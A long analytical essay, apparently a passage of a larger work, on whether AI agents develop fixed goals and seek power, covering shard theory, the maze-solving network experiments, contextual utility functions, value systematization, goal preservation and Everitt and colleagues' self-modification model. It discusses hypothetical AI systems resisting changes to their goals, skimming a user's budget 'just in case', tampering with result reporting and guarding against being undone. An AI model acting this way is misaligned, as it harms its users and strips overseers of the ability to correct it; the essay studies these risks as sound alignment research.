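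Companies seem to mix effectual and causal reasoning. Nguyen-Duc, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2021), in *The entrepreneurial logic of startup software development*, interviewed people at 40 software startups and identified 621 events that reflected one or the other. Every startup was either mainly effectual or mixed. Building a first version with just enough features for early customers tended to be effectual, whereas testing the software tended to be causal. A startup can therefore have quite definite goals for the week without having settled what it will become.

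The mixture also changes over time. Sarasvathy expects founders to rely on effectuation early on and to become more causal as their market becomes predictable (Perry et al., 2012). If people start from their means because they can't forecast, highly capable artificial agents may have less reason to do so, since they may predict better than people. But a world full of other capable agents might be harder to predict, which would favour effectuation.

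The studies show that people can be very successful without deciding in advance which product or market to pursue, which is evidence against the idea that competence requires a detailed goal from the start. But the researchers chose experts who had already succeeded, so the studies do not show that effectuation caused the success. The sample leaves out founders who reasoned the same way and failed, as well as those who made a modest living and wanted nothing more.

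The choice of experts also makes it hard to learn how much power effectual agents seek. *What Makes Entrepreneurs Entrepreneurial?* (Sarasvathy, 2005) describes 30 entrepreneurs with companies worth between $200 million and $6.5 billion. They ended up with a lot of money and influence, whatever they thought about affordable loss at the beginning. That could be because effectual reasoning leads to growth, or only because the researchers looked for founders of large companies.

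Even a perfect study of founders would leave open some questions about artificial agents. Founders need sleep, get bored, answer to courts and have other things to do, any of which might limit how much they try to acquire. They also depend on partners who can refuse to work with them. An artificial agent that could copy itself to do the partners' work would have less need to let anyone else influence its goals.

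## The view that learned agents are collections of context-dependent drives

According to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values, learning from experience or, for an artificial agent, from training need not produce a single goal. It produces shards, learned influences on decisions that are active in some contexts and not in others. If capable agents are collections of shards, the usual assumptions of the coherence and instrumental convergence arguments no longer hold, although such agents could come to seek power in other ways.

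### How reward builds a shard

*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* repeats the theory's main example, a baby who likes juice. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The baby happens to grab a pouch and drink from it, and the taste activates the brain's reward circuitry.
2. The brain strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. The baby becomes more likely to grab a pouch it can see, but no more likely to look for one it can't see.
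3. One day the baby wanders around, finds a pouch and drinks. This strengthens the computations behind the search.
4. As the child learns where things are in the house, it can plan a route to the juice. The juice shard now affects its plans as well as its reflexes.

Other rewards build other shards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. It shapes the person's values, but the person may come to care about the friend rather than the reward.

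When several shards are active, they influence the decision jointly. Suppose training has left the workshop agent with a toy shard, active on wet days, and a furniture shard, active when a customer is in the shop. The toy shard adds 3 points to the plan of making a toy and 2 to making a doll's chair. The furniture shard adds 3 points to making a full-sized chair and 2 to making a doll's chair. On a wet day with a customer, the agent makes the doll's chair, which totals 4 points, though neither shard gives it the most points. On a wet day with an empty shop the agent makes a toy, and on a dry day with a customer it makes a full-sized chair, but no part of it stores an overall objective.

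Some animals seem to choose actions in a similar way. In the lamprey, a parasitic fish, separate brain regions specialise in behaviours such as fleeing and tracking prey, and each sends a signal whose strength depends on the circumstances. A structure called the striatum lets the strongest signal control the muscles.

*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, says the programme aims to explain how an agent's history of reinforcement relates to the values it learns. The theory is still informal, and nobody has given a precise rule for identifying a shard in a network. Its emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences, which may make human values less dependent on context than the theory suggests. For example, someone who decides to become a vegetarian may change what they eat at home, at work and on holiday, without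 a separate history of reward in each place.

### The maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides the best early evidence for shards in an artificial agent. It studies a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

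Mini and colleagues tested whether features of the maze could predict this choice. They fitted a statistical model to about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The model used the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the split to the cheese. It predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that the network would reach the cheese.

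An agent with a fixed goal could also show some of this pattern. If it valued the cheese and the corner and disliked walking, it would go to nearby cheese and ignore distant cheese. But such an agent should measure distance only in steps. Even after the researchers controlled for steps, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese helped predict what the network would do, so cheese just behind a wall seems to have attracted the network more than the walk to it would justify.

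The researchers then looked inside the network, which has 128 channels about halfway through. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. Eleven of these channels appeared to track the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced the activations in these eleven channels with ones from a different maze. The swap changed the network's most likely move at the split 40 per cent of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11 per cent of the time when it was in the same place.

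Changing just one activation out of 32,768 often sent the network to a new part of the maze. The researchers could not send it everywhere, and places far from the route to the top right were harder to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all eleven channels, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

They could also weaken one tendency and strengthen another. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran. This made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, though adding the difference had no effect. A similar edit made it more likely to go to the corner, and the two edits could be combined without interfering with each other. We would expect this if separate mechanisms push the network towards the cheese and the corner.

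Still, the edits may have changed whether the network detected the cheese, not how strongly it pursued it. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A network whose goal was always the cheese, but which often failed to detect it outside the usual region and then went to the corner by default, would behave in much the same way. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the network's behaviour depends on context than that its goals do.

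*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a later paper on the same network, suggests a possible source of the mistake. It reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer amount to directions such as "go up" or "go right". Following these directions leads to the cheese when it is in the top-right region, but often leads to the top right even when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers have also used similar edits to steer language models.

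### Utility functions that change with the context

A forum essay from April 2026 applies the same idea to AI agents in general and draws a stronger conclusion. An ordinary utility function u(s) gives each state of the world s a number. The essay replaces it with a contextual utility function u(s, c), where c is the context in which the agent evaluates the options, not the context in which an outcome occurs. The workshop agent that stops caring about toys in dry weather depends on context in this way. The essay calls an agent "monomaniacal" if c makes no difference to its utilities, even if the agent wants many things.

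The essay then argues that contextual utility functions vastly outnumber ordinary ones. With k possible utility values, n states and m contexts, there are k^n ordinary functions and k^(nm) contextual ones. Suppose the workshop agent rates chairs, boats and toys as either good or bad, and there are four kinds of weather. There are 2^3 = 8 ways to rate the products if the weather makes no difference, and 2^12 = 4,096 ways if it can. Only one in 512 of these functions is unaffected by the weather, and with realistic numbers of states and contexts the fraction is practically zero. Since machine learning starts with random policies, the essay concludes that agents begin with a strong bias towards context-dependent goals.

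The essay also argues that training is unlikely to remove the bias. Suppose the best route to D goes from A through B and C. One agent wants D all along and works out the route. Another wants B when at A, C when at B, and D when at C. Both take the same route and get the same reward, so training cannot distinguish them, but they may behave very differently in a situation neither has seen before.

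If this is right, an agent that starts collecting money to make paperclips might come to want only the money, or might lose interest and undo its work. A superintelligence transforming the world would keep entering unfamiliar situations, where its goals could change again. The essay therefore holds that the usual instrumental convergence arguments no longer apply to such agents, and that their effects on the world might largely cancel out, though it accepts that they could still do a lot of harm.

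### Testing the counting argument

The weak point in the counting argument is that training does not pick functions at random. Suppose a network trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs has to label 20 new ones. There are 2^20, or about a million, ways to label them, and only one is entirely correct. If training picked at random among all the functions that fit the training photographs, the network would get about ten of the new ones right. Real networks do far better, because training is more likely to produce some functions than others.

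Training tends to favour simplicity, which can cancel out the advantage in numbers. Suppose the probability of learning a function halves with each extra yes-or-no fact needed to specify it. In the workshop, a function that ignores the weather takes three such facts, and one that depends on it takes twelve. The eight simple functions then have a total weight of 8 × 1/8 = 1, and the other 4,088 have a total of 4,088 × 1/4,096, which is also about 1. The odds are roughly even, instead of 511 to 1. Real training does not follow this rule exactly, but the example shows how much the conclusion depends on what training favours.

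A single goal might also have an advantage because it is useful more often. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which discusses AI systems that aim to do well in training, notes that training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more circumstances. If an agent wants D wherever it starts, training can reinforce that desire on every trip.

The essay replies that an agent pursuing a distant goal needs an accurate model of the world, whereas an agent with local wants only has to react correctly at each step. That is a good reason to expect local wants on a route with three steps. But if the agent has to reach D from a million starting points, it may be simpler to learn one goal and a way of finding routes. Networks can learn to plan in this way. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism a network uses to plan in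 Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game.

The maze results also count against the essay's claim that nothing constrains an agent's goals in unfamiliar situations. When the cheese was in new places, the network usually went towards the cheese or the corner, both of which had been associated with reward in training, rather than wandering at random. If more capable agents are similar, their goals may vary with context, but only within a small and partly predictable set.

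Even if the counting argument worked, it would not show that agents stop seeking power, because an agent with a random utility function in each context would be much like the earlier system that gets a new utility function every session. The essay's claim that efforts to gain power may not accumulate over time is better supported.

### Clean and messy goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a less extreme picture in his report *Scheming AIs*. An agent has clean goal-directedness if its mind divides into a goal and a separate engine for pursuing goals, so that someone could change the goal without changing the engine. In an agent with messy goal-directedness, goals, beliefs, skills and habits are hard to separate. Carlsmith thinks humans are somewhere in between. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also take a cookie just because they walked past the jar.

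Training favors both explicit means-end reasoning and habits. Explicit reasoning helps AI systems deal with new obstacles, which people want them to do, while habits are quicker in familiar settings. A bond trader with the right instincts can beat one who reasons through every trade, although those instincts might be useless in a cryptocurrency market. Carlsmith therefore expects even somewhat superhuman systems to remain messy to some extent.

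Messiness can make it harder to pursue a goal for purely instrumental reasons. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people working on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants the wages for animal charities, while Fred loves doing the work efficiently. Bob will probably be worse at the job, because his compassion distracts him. Similarly, a messy AI system that only pretended to share its developers' aims might do worse in training than one that shared them.

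But messy agents can still seek power, as humans do. Knowing that an agent often has goals and reasons well about how to achieve them may be enough to predict that it will seek power. Carlsmith still lists confusion about goal-directedness, especially too much focus on expected utility maximisers, among the most likely ways that the whole discussion of AI alignment could be misguided.

### Drives that switch off

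How much power an agent made up of drives would seek also depends on whether those drives have limits. A homeostatic agent tries to keep certain quantities near a set level, as a body does with temperature and blood sugar, while a maximiser always wants more of something.

Suppose the workshop agent wants to have 2 litres of glue. If g is the amount it has, its utility could be −(g − 2)². It buys glue when it runs low and stops at 2 litres. This agent is coherent and has a fixed goal, even though it seems eager for glue on some days and indifferent on others. The shape of its utility function keeps its demands modest, so homeostasis and changing goals are different kinds of protection.

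The protection is weaker if the agent looks ahead. Suppose it uses one pot of glue a week, and each weekly delivery has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. With no spare pots, one failure leaves it without glue. With one spare, it runs out only after two failures in a row, which has a probability of 1 per cent, and a second spare reduces this to 0.1 per cent. The first spare cuts the risk by 9 percentage points and the second by only 0.9. If storage has a cost, the agent will soon stop buying. If storage is free, or the agent cares enormously about tiny risks, it could keep buying pots and might eventually try to control the glue factory.

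A single drive without a limit can also undo the effect of the limits on all the others. An agent that has satisfied nine homeostatic drives can spend the rest of its time on a tenth that it can never satisfy. It therefore matters whether training would produce an unlimited drive, especially one for power.

### Valuing power for itself

In a post on intrinsic power-seeking, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues that people will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably and with little supervision, and that many of these tasks involve gaining some form of power. Training will then repeatedly reinforce the computations that led the system to seek power. He thinks there is "a decent chance" that some of these computations will favour gaining power for the system's own sake and not only for the user's benefit. For example, a system might buy extra computing time or skim a little money from its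 user's budget "just in case".

On this view, instrumental convergence comes from the agent's training history rather than its reasoning. Suppose an agent trains on 20 kinds of task, one of which is making chairs, with 50 tasks of each kind. If getting more money helps with 12 of the kinds, training can reinforce getting money on 600 tasks but chair-making on only 50. The agent may come to want money, originally a means to other ends, even when it has none of those ends in mind. Evolution seems to have had a similar effect on humans, who value friendship and play for their own sake, although both probably helped their ancestors survive and have children.

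The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that these drives do not really differ from ordinary instrumental ones. A good agent keeps some savings and adds safety checks to its code even when it can't say what they will be needed for, just as people buy insurance. At some level, every agent also has to act without asking why. Turner said, in a reply that another reader passed on, that the parts of the network are not small agents with desires of their own. He meant that the agent as a whole would seek power without any larger plan that called for it.

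The two accounts make different predictions in some cases. Suppose an agent has all the money it needs for its task and knows that any surplus will disappear at midnight. An agent that wants money only as a means has no reason to ask for more, whereas one that values money for itself may ask anyway. The difference especially matters for agents without fixed goals, because a desire for power could persist while their other goals change. But Turner's argument also depends on what training punishes. If users object whenever a system takes more than its task requires, training might reinforce restraint instead. A power shard could also be active only in contexts similar to those in which it formed, such as running a business.

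### When drives stop undercutting one another

A collection of drives might also seek power because power is a good compromise between them. Suppose the workshop agent has shards for toys, furniture and boats, and each adds 5 points to its own project and 2 to earning money. If all three are active, earning money gets 6 points and each project gets 5, so the agent earns money. If only the boat shard is active, the agent builds a boat. An agent like this would seek resources mainly when thinking about many of its concerns at once, for example when planning the year ahead.

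Shards can also interfere with each other. On wet days the agent might saw up its chair boards to make toys, and on dry days sell its toy paint to replace the boards. If it notices the waste, it could reserve some boards for chairs and keep the paint, which would serve both shards better. Shard theorists sometimes describe such arrangements as bargains. A bargain is possible only if both shards can affect the same decision, so a toy shard that is completely inactive on dry days cannot stop the agent from selling the paint then unless the agent has made the arrangement in advance.

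In a forum discussion of whether strong coherence is natural, one commenter pointed out that several seemingly opposed claims can all be true. Developers may well build agents that pursue goals, and this goal-directedness may consist of shards. The agents may become more coherent as their shards stop interfering with one another, and may resolve the conflicts they notice among things they care about. But they may not want to become utility maximisers in every respect, because this would require changes that conflict with their existing preferences.

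Others doubted the last claim. One thought that a superintelligent agent made of shards would examine its own messy influences and turn them into something more like a utility function, to get more of what it wanted. This is possible, but it assumes that the agent would regard the mess as a defect. A person who enjoys both concerts and hiking can stop double-booking weekends without deciding how many hikes a concert is worth. Another participant made the stronger objection that an agent could leave its own values alone and still build a separate system that maximises a fixed goal, as humans, whose own values shift, might do.

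### Values that become simpler

Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how an agent could develop broader and more stable goals even if nobody exploits its inconsistencies. In value systematization, an agent learns to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is a utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as other people and comes to see most of them as ways of promoting welfare.

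An AI system might first learn to value curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources, because each led to reward. It could then systematise these into a single value, gaining power over the world. Its behaviour might be acceptable at first, because its other values would keep these three in check, but the new value could outweigh those others. Systematisation can also have good results. A system that valued obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

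Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, meaning the preservation of existing values. Neural networks are biased towards simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this bias to help the networks generalise. Conservatism is favoured because each step of training usually changes a network only slightly, and developers have reason to avoid sudden changes in its behaviour. Ngo expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than humans, because they have more capacity than brains do and less need to compress their values. This is one reason he doubts that they would come to care only about something as alien as tiny molecular shapes. He considers power a more plausible end point, since it is a fairly simple concept and closer to what they valued before.

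Conflicting values may not create any need to systematise. People rarely look for a general principle behind their taste in food, and when two values conflict they often go with whichever feels stronger at the time. An agent may have more reason to look for a principle when it faces a new situation that its old values do not cover. Ngo compares this to a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. If AI systems behave similarly, tests in familiar settings could miss this change in their values.

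Training can also make values narrower. If an agent values resources in general but developers then train it on tasks where money is the only resource, it may come to value only money. Ngo calls this value concretization, and thinks it could remove harmful broad goals that rarely affect what the agent does. For example, an agent trained only in one workshop might lose an unused ambition to run the whole timber trade. A general desire for resources would be more useful to an agent that faces new kinds of work every week.

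## Does an agent have reason to keep the goals it has?

An agent's goals might also become fixed because the agent protects them. If an agent with changing goals has reason to keep whatever goals it currently has, it should eventually stop them from changing, and arguments about fixed goals would apply to it from then on. Ngo doubts that coherence theorems keep goals stable and relies on this argument instead.

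### The case for keeping a goal

Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against what it used to want. Since a new goal changes all of an agent's later behaviour, he expects AI systems to guard their utility functions carefully.

Bostrom ranks the motive to preserve one's goals above survival for software agents, because software can copy itself. A program whose goal is to make paperclips loses little if someone deletes one copy and another carries on with the same goal. It would lose far more if every copy survived but their goal changed to making staples.

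Both writers allow exceptions. An agent might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never affect a decision. It might come to value revenge for its own sake, and let its rivals see this, to deter attacks. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that partners will trust it. In each case the change serves the goals the agent already has, so the exceptions don't conflict with the argument. But they make the argument less useful for prediction, and such changes might be common among agents that can inspect one another's goals.

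### Marian and the blue wall

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that a rational agent therefore has to keep it. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends on the basis of reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis can rely only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to hold even for agents that have no good reasons for their ends.

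An agent violates means-rationality when it has a goal but fails to take the means the goal requires. Once an agent drops a goal, it no longer needs to take those means, so according to Southan, Ward and Semler, it never has the goal while failing to take them. They call this the timing problem. They claim only that an agent that dropped its goals would not be instrumentally irrational, and do not predict that agents will do so.

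A critic tested the argument by adapting one of their own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints half the wall, doesn't press the button, and on the second day has no interest in finishing. According to the timing argument, she did nothing irrational on either day, because she painted while she had the goal and stopped once she had lost it.

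The critic thinks Marian was irrational when she decided, on the first day, not to press the button. She still wanted the wall to be blue, and she knew it wouldn't be unless she pressed the button.

Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to get rid of something today that you will need for your goal tomorrow. Marian would make that mistake if she gave away her only tin of paint on the first evening. But they make an exception for giving up the goal itself, because she will then never fail at a goal she still has.

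This answer depends too much on when the failure happens. Marian could do everything right and still fail because rain ruined the wall. She could also give away her paint and still get a blue wall because a neighbour painted it. Giving the paint away would be a mistake whether or not the wall ended up blue, and she would make that mistake on the first evening, when she also decides about the button. Her indifference on the second day does not change what she wanted when she made that decision.

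The exception does fit some goals. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Marian may want to go swimming tomorrow only if she still feels like it then, in which case she has no reason tonight to protect the wish. Similarly, she can ignore the button if she wants a blue wall only on the condition that she still wants one tomorrow, but not if she wants the wall to be blue whatever she feels then. Southan, Ward and Semler are right that having a goal does not always commit an agent to keeping it. But their argument seems to fail for unconditional goals about how the world will turn out, which are the goals Omohundro and Bostrom have in mind.

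Other work on instrumental rationality suggests that the first evening matters. Sergio Tenenbaum holds that the requirement to take sufficient means comes from actions under way. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, he describes baking a cake as a "gappy" action, because not everything the baker does in the meantime is a means to the cake. Marian could likewise be in the middle of painting the wall while she eats supper, so the requirement would cover her decision about the button. Brunero argues that people can be instrumentally irrational about an intention before they start to act on it. If so, Marian could make the same mistake before she opened the paint.

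### Whether a goal gives an agent a reason

The critic's argument assumes that wanting a blue wall gives Marian some reason to do what is needed to get one. Schroeder's *Instrumental Mythology* (2005) sets out the disputed principle that if someone has an end, and an act is a necessary means to it, there is a reason for them to do the act. Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, objects that a murderer cannot create a reason to poison somebody just by making it his goal to kill them.

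One alternative is that the means inherit whatever reasons support the end. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) argues that this has unacceptable implications when an agent has several permissible options. Suppose the workshop agent had equally good reasons to make a chair and a boat, and picked the chair. The reasons for the boat would be just as good as before, so the agent would have as much reason to buy a sail as to buy chair legs. It would also have no reason to keep its choice of the chair from changing overnight. This matters for agents that pick their goals as they go, because they may often pick between equally good ones.

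However, an observer can often predict what an agent will do without deciding whether it has good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what someone has reason to do from what would be rationally coherent for them to do. The murderer in Raz's example may have no reason at all to buy poison, but if he plans competently, he will buy it. He will also refuse a pill that would make him fond of his victim. The prediction depends on whether an agent judges the future by its current goals.

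### Three ways of scoring the future

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the usual argument that a utility maximiser will never choose to alter its own goal. The argument assumes that the agent cares only about maximising its present utility function and is intelligent enough to predict when an action would change that function. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

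In their model, each action can change the agent's utility function as well as the world. At step t, the agent scores its options by

E[Σ γ^(k−t) u(h_k)],

where the sum runs over the present step and all later ones, h_k is everything that has happened up to the end of step k, and γ is the discount rate. The formula does not specify which utility function u the agent uses, or whether it takes account of how a new function would change its later choices. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

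- A realistic agent scores every step by its present utility function and foresees how a new function would change its behaviour.
- A hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have once that step is over.
- An ignorant agent scores every step by its present function but does not foresee that a new function would change its behaviour.

Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips in each of two steps, and its present function gives 1 point per paperclip. During the first step, it can also switch to a function that gives 100 points for every step, whatever happens. After switching, it would have no reason to do anything, so assume that it makes no more paperclips. Without discounting, the scores are:

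| Agent | Keep the function | Switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Keep |
| Hedonistic | 10 + 10 = 20 | 100 + 100 = 200 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Either |

The realistic agent resists the change because it would result in 10 fewer paperclips. The hedonistic agent welcomes it because the new goal is easy to satisfy. The ignorant agent is indifferent, and if it happens to switch, it will end up with 10 paperclips when it expected 20.

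Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. If each step can score at most 1, a hedonistic agent gets the highest possible total by adopting a utility function that gives 1 to everything. An ignorant agent gets the same score whether or not it modifies itself. A realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will modify itself only in ways that keep its later actions optimal by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues' result also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

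A realistic agent can therefore still change its goal if the change makes no difference to what it does. An agent that wants paperclips could start to want staples as well if it will never have a chance to make any. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. It doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. A realistic chess agent would refuse to rewrite its goal so that every position counted as a win, but might still tamper with the program that reports the results.

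An agent that gives up its goals easily may still be unsafe. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a chess agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility permanently to the maximum. It no longer cares about chess, but it may care a great deal about stopping anyone from undoing the change. They warn that in the worst case such an agent would care only about surviving, though it might instead be indifferent to shutdown.

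Whether Marian presses the button depends on which kind of scoring she uses. If she is realistic, she presses it. If she is ignorant, she expects to finish the wall anyway and sees no need to press. If she is hedonistic, her choice depends on how easy her new goal would be to satisfy. Southan, Ward and Semler do not claim that she should be hedonistic, but their argument suggests a further rule, on which a failure counts only if she still has the goal when it happens. She would then record no failures whether she finished the wall or lost interest in it. But if there were a 10 per cent chance of rain ruining the wall, she could avoid that risk of failure by dropping the goal. An agent that wanted only to minimise such failures would therefore have a reason to drop every risky goal, which goes further than Southan, Ward and Semler intend.

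### Changes that are not worth preventing

Even a realistic agent may let its goals change if resisting would take too many resources. Carlsmith imagines a paperclip maximiser that will become a blue-paperclip maximiser and have to use some of its resources for paint. Suppose the change would reduce its second-step output from 10 paperclips to 8, and preventing it would reduce its first-step output from 10 to 7. Allowing the change produces 10 + 8 = 18 paperclips and preventing it produces 7 + 10 = 17, so the agent allows it. If the agent were going to want staples instead, allowing the change would produce only 10 paperclips, so the agent would prevent it and make 17.

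A small change in goals matters more the longer the agent acts on it. If 50 steps follow the first one, the blue paint means 100 fewer paperclips in all, so giving up 3 to avoid it is worthwhile. An agent with long-term aims therefore has more reason to protect its goals than one that will finish its work tomorrow.

Carlsmith also suggests that an agent that could not tolerate small changes to its goals would achieve little in a world that kept altering them, so some tolerance may be the default. People seem to have this tolerance, since they read new books and make new friends without worrying much about how their values will change. It isn't clear whether artificial agents would share it, because that depends on why people have it.

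### Choosing as a series of selves

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires stable preferences in their own right. Brian Hedden argues that it does not. His theory of time-slice rationality holds that all the requirements of rationality concern a person at a single time. What you wanted yesterday, or will want tomorrow, should affect your decision now only in the way that other people's attitudes might. On his view, Marian can rationally ignore on the second day a goal she no longer has, just as she could ignore her neighbour's.

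Hedden's theory implies that Marian should press the button on the first day, although it may seem to support Southan, Ward and Semler. On this theory, we judge her only by what she wants and can do at that time. She wants the wall to be blue, and she can press the button to make sure that someone will finish it. She should press it for the same reason that she might pay a painter. An agent can therefore have an instrumental reason to keep its goals even if rationality never requires stable preferences as such.

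The case for more unity over time is largely practical. An agent that foresees a change of goals may waste resources guarding against its future self. Suppose the workshop agent wants chairs in winter but will want boats in spring. It can make six chairs, but in spring it would break them up and build three boats. To prevent this, it could spend part of the winter locking away its chairs and spare timber, which would leave it with four chairs and no boats. If it could rely on itself to leave the chairs alone and use only the spare timber, it would have six chairs and one boat. That outcome serves both its winter goal and its spring goal better than locking everything away.

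The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and keeps to it even if it would later prefer to do something else. The workshop agent would leave the chairs alone in spring because that was the plan, although by then it would rather have three boats than one. Resolute choice gives an agent some of the benefits of a fixed goal without requiring one.

Hedden would ask why the spring agent should keep to the plan, since it now wants boats and the winter is over. This question is hard for McClennen, because the agent already has the benefits of being trustworthy and could get two more boats by breaking up the chairs. One reply is that we need not judge the plan only from the chooser's standpoint. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* notes that game theorists can model a person as a series of "timeslices" with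 different preferences, which face the same problems of cooperation as separate people. It finds the case for giving priority to the chooser's standpoint less appealing if we think of people this way.

Whether artificial agents can be resolute may matter more for predicting their behavior than whether they ought to be. An agent that cannot trust its later self to follow a plan has more reason to prevent its goals from changing, while it still can, than an agent that can bind itself to the plan.

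### Which agents would fix their goals

An agent has reason to keep a goal if it foresees that the goal will change, cares about what happens afterward, judges that future by its present goal, and can prevent the change without giving up too much. These conditions can hold even if its goals have often changed before. The workshop agent, for example, may want chairs forever if it learns to edit its own goals in February, or boats if it learns in April. Goal preservation can explain why an agent's goals might become fixed, but not which goals they will be.

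An agent whose goals depend on context may or may not have reason to keep them. If on wet days it wants to have as many toys as possible, it has reason to make itself care about toys on dry days too. If it only wants to make toys while it is raining, it loses nothing when the rain stops and the desire goes away. Similarly, a means-first agent may want to make a chest only as long as it has the oak, so it can drop the goal if it loses the oak. It might become attached to the chest once it has started work, but even then it has no reason to keep the goal after the chest is finished.

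An undecided agent has no reason of this kind, because it has no goal to protect yet. An agent that cares only about today also lacks such a reason, as does one whose present aim is to satisfy whatever goals it has later.

The difference between that last agent and one whose goals merely change matters to designers who want an AI system to learn what to value. Everitt and colleagues note that if learning works by changing the system's utility function, a realistic system will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. A system with the fixed goal of satisfying its users' wishes would have reason to keep learning what those wishes are, because it knows it doesn't fully understand them.

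## Do undecided goals make options worth more or less?

An agent that has not chosen a goal still has to decide what to do in the meantime. Suppose the workshop agent will pick its next project in the morning, and tonight it can pay for tools that would let it make more things. It may have more reason to pay than an agent that already knows it wants to make a chair, because it might need any of the tools. Or it may have less reason, because it can pick a project that suits the tools it has. Which is true for a given agent depends on where its goals come from and whether it cares now about the goals it will have later.

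### Preference for flexibility

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) gave the first view its standard form. Kreps, an economist, studied choices between menus, which are sets of options from which a person will later pick one. Someone who knows what they will pick has no use for the other options. If the workshop agent is sure to make a chair, a kit for making either a chair or a boat is worth no more to it than a kit for a chair.

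Kreps allowed people to prefer a combined menu to either of its parts. He required only that a menu be at least as good as any smaller menu inside it, and that options which add nothing to a menu still add nothing after the menu grows. He proved that anyone who ranks menus consistently and meets these conditions acts as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a menu M is then

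V(M) = Σ_s p(s) × max_{x∈M} u(x, s),

where s is a possible taste, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is the value of option x to someone with that taste.

Suppose the workshop agent is equally likely to wake up preferring chairs or boats, and that it values its favourite at 10 and the other at 4. The chair kit has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and so does the boat kit. The combined kit is worth 10, because the agent can build its favourite either way. The agent would therefore pay up to 3 more for the combined kit, even though it will use only half of it.

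This agent is coherent in one respect, because its ranking of menus can stay the same while its tastes change, and one function represents that ranking. But the formula assumes that the agent cares tonight about satisfying the taste it will have tomorrow. An equally undecided agent could lack this concern, and then the combined kit would have no special appeal to it.

Kreps's theorem does not determine which tastes the agent might have, because different lists of tastes can produce the same ranking of menus. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) fixed this by considering a richer set of choices. It also let the agent prefer commitment in some cases. Someone on a diet, for example, might prefer a menu without cake because they don't want to satisfy the taste that would choose it. Being undecided therefore makes having more options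 attractive only if the agent wants to satisfy most of the tastes it might have.

An agent's tastes may also keep changing after its first choice. Krishna and Sadowski, in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, extend Kreps's model to decisions that affect later menus, such as how much to save. A small example, not from their paper, shows how changing tastes can increase the value of a stockpile. Suppose an agent can use a board once, on either of two days, and the value of using it is a new random number between 0 and 1 each day. Waiting for the second day yields 0.5 on average, so the agent uses the board on the first day only if that is worth more than 0.5. This happens half the time and then yields 0.75 on average, so the board is worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. If the agent's taste stayed the same on both days, the board would be worth 0.5 on average.

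The effect may fade as the agent's tastes become more settled. *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice* (Kraus and Sagi, 1999) develops a theory of changing tastes in which the range of tastes an agent might come to have can narrow but never widen. Once the workshop agent rules out ever preferring boats, it has no reason to pay extra for the combined kit.

### An agent that will learn its goal later

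The POWER measure has much the same structure as Kreps's formula, because it averages the best the agent could do under each reward function. Turner and colleagues use it to study agents that already have their reward functions, but it applies equally well to an agent that will learn its reward function later.

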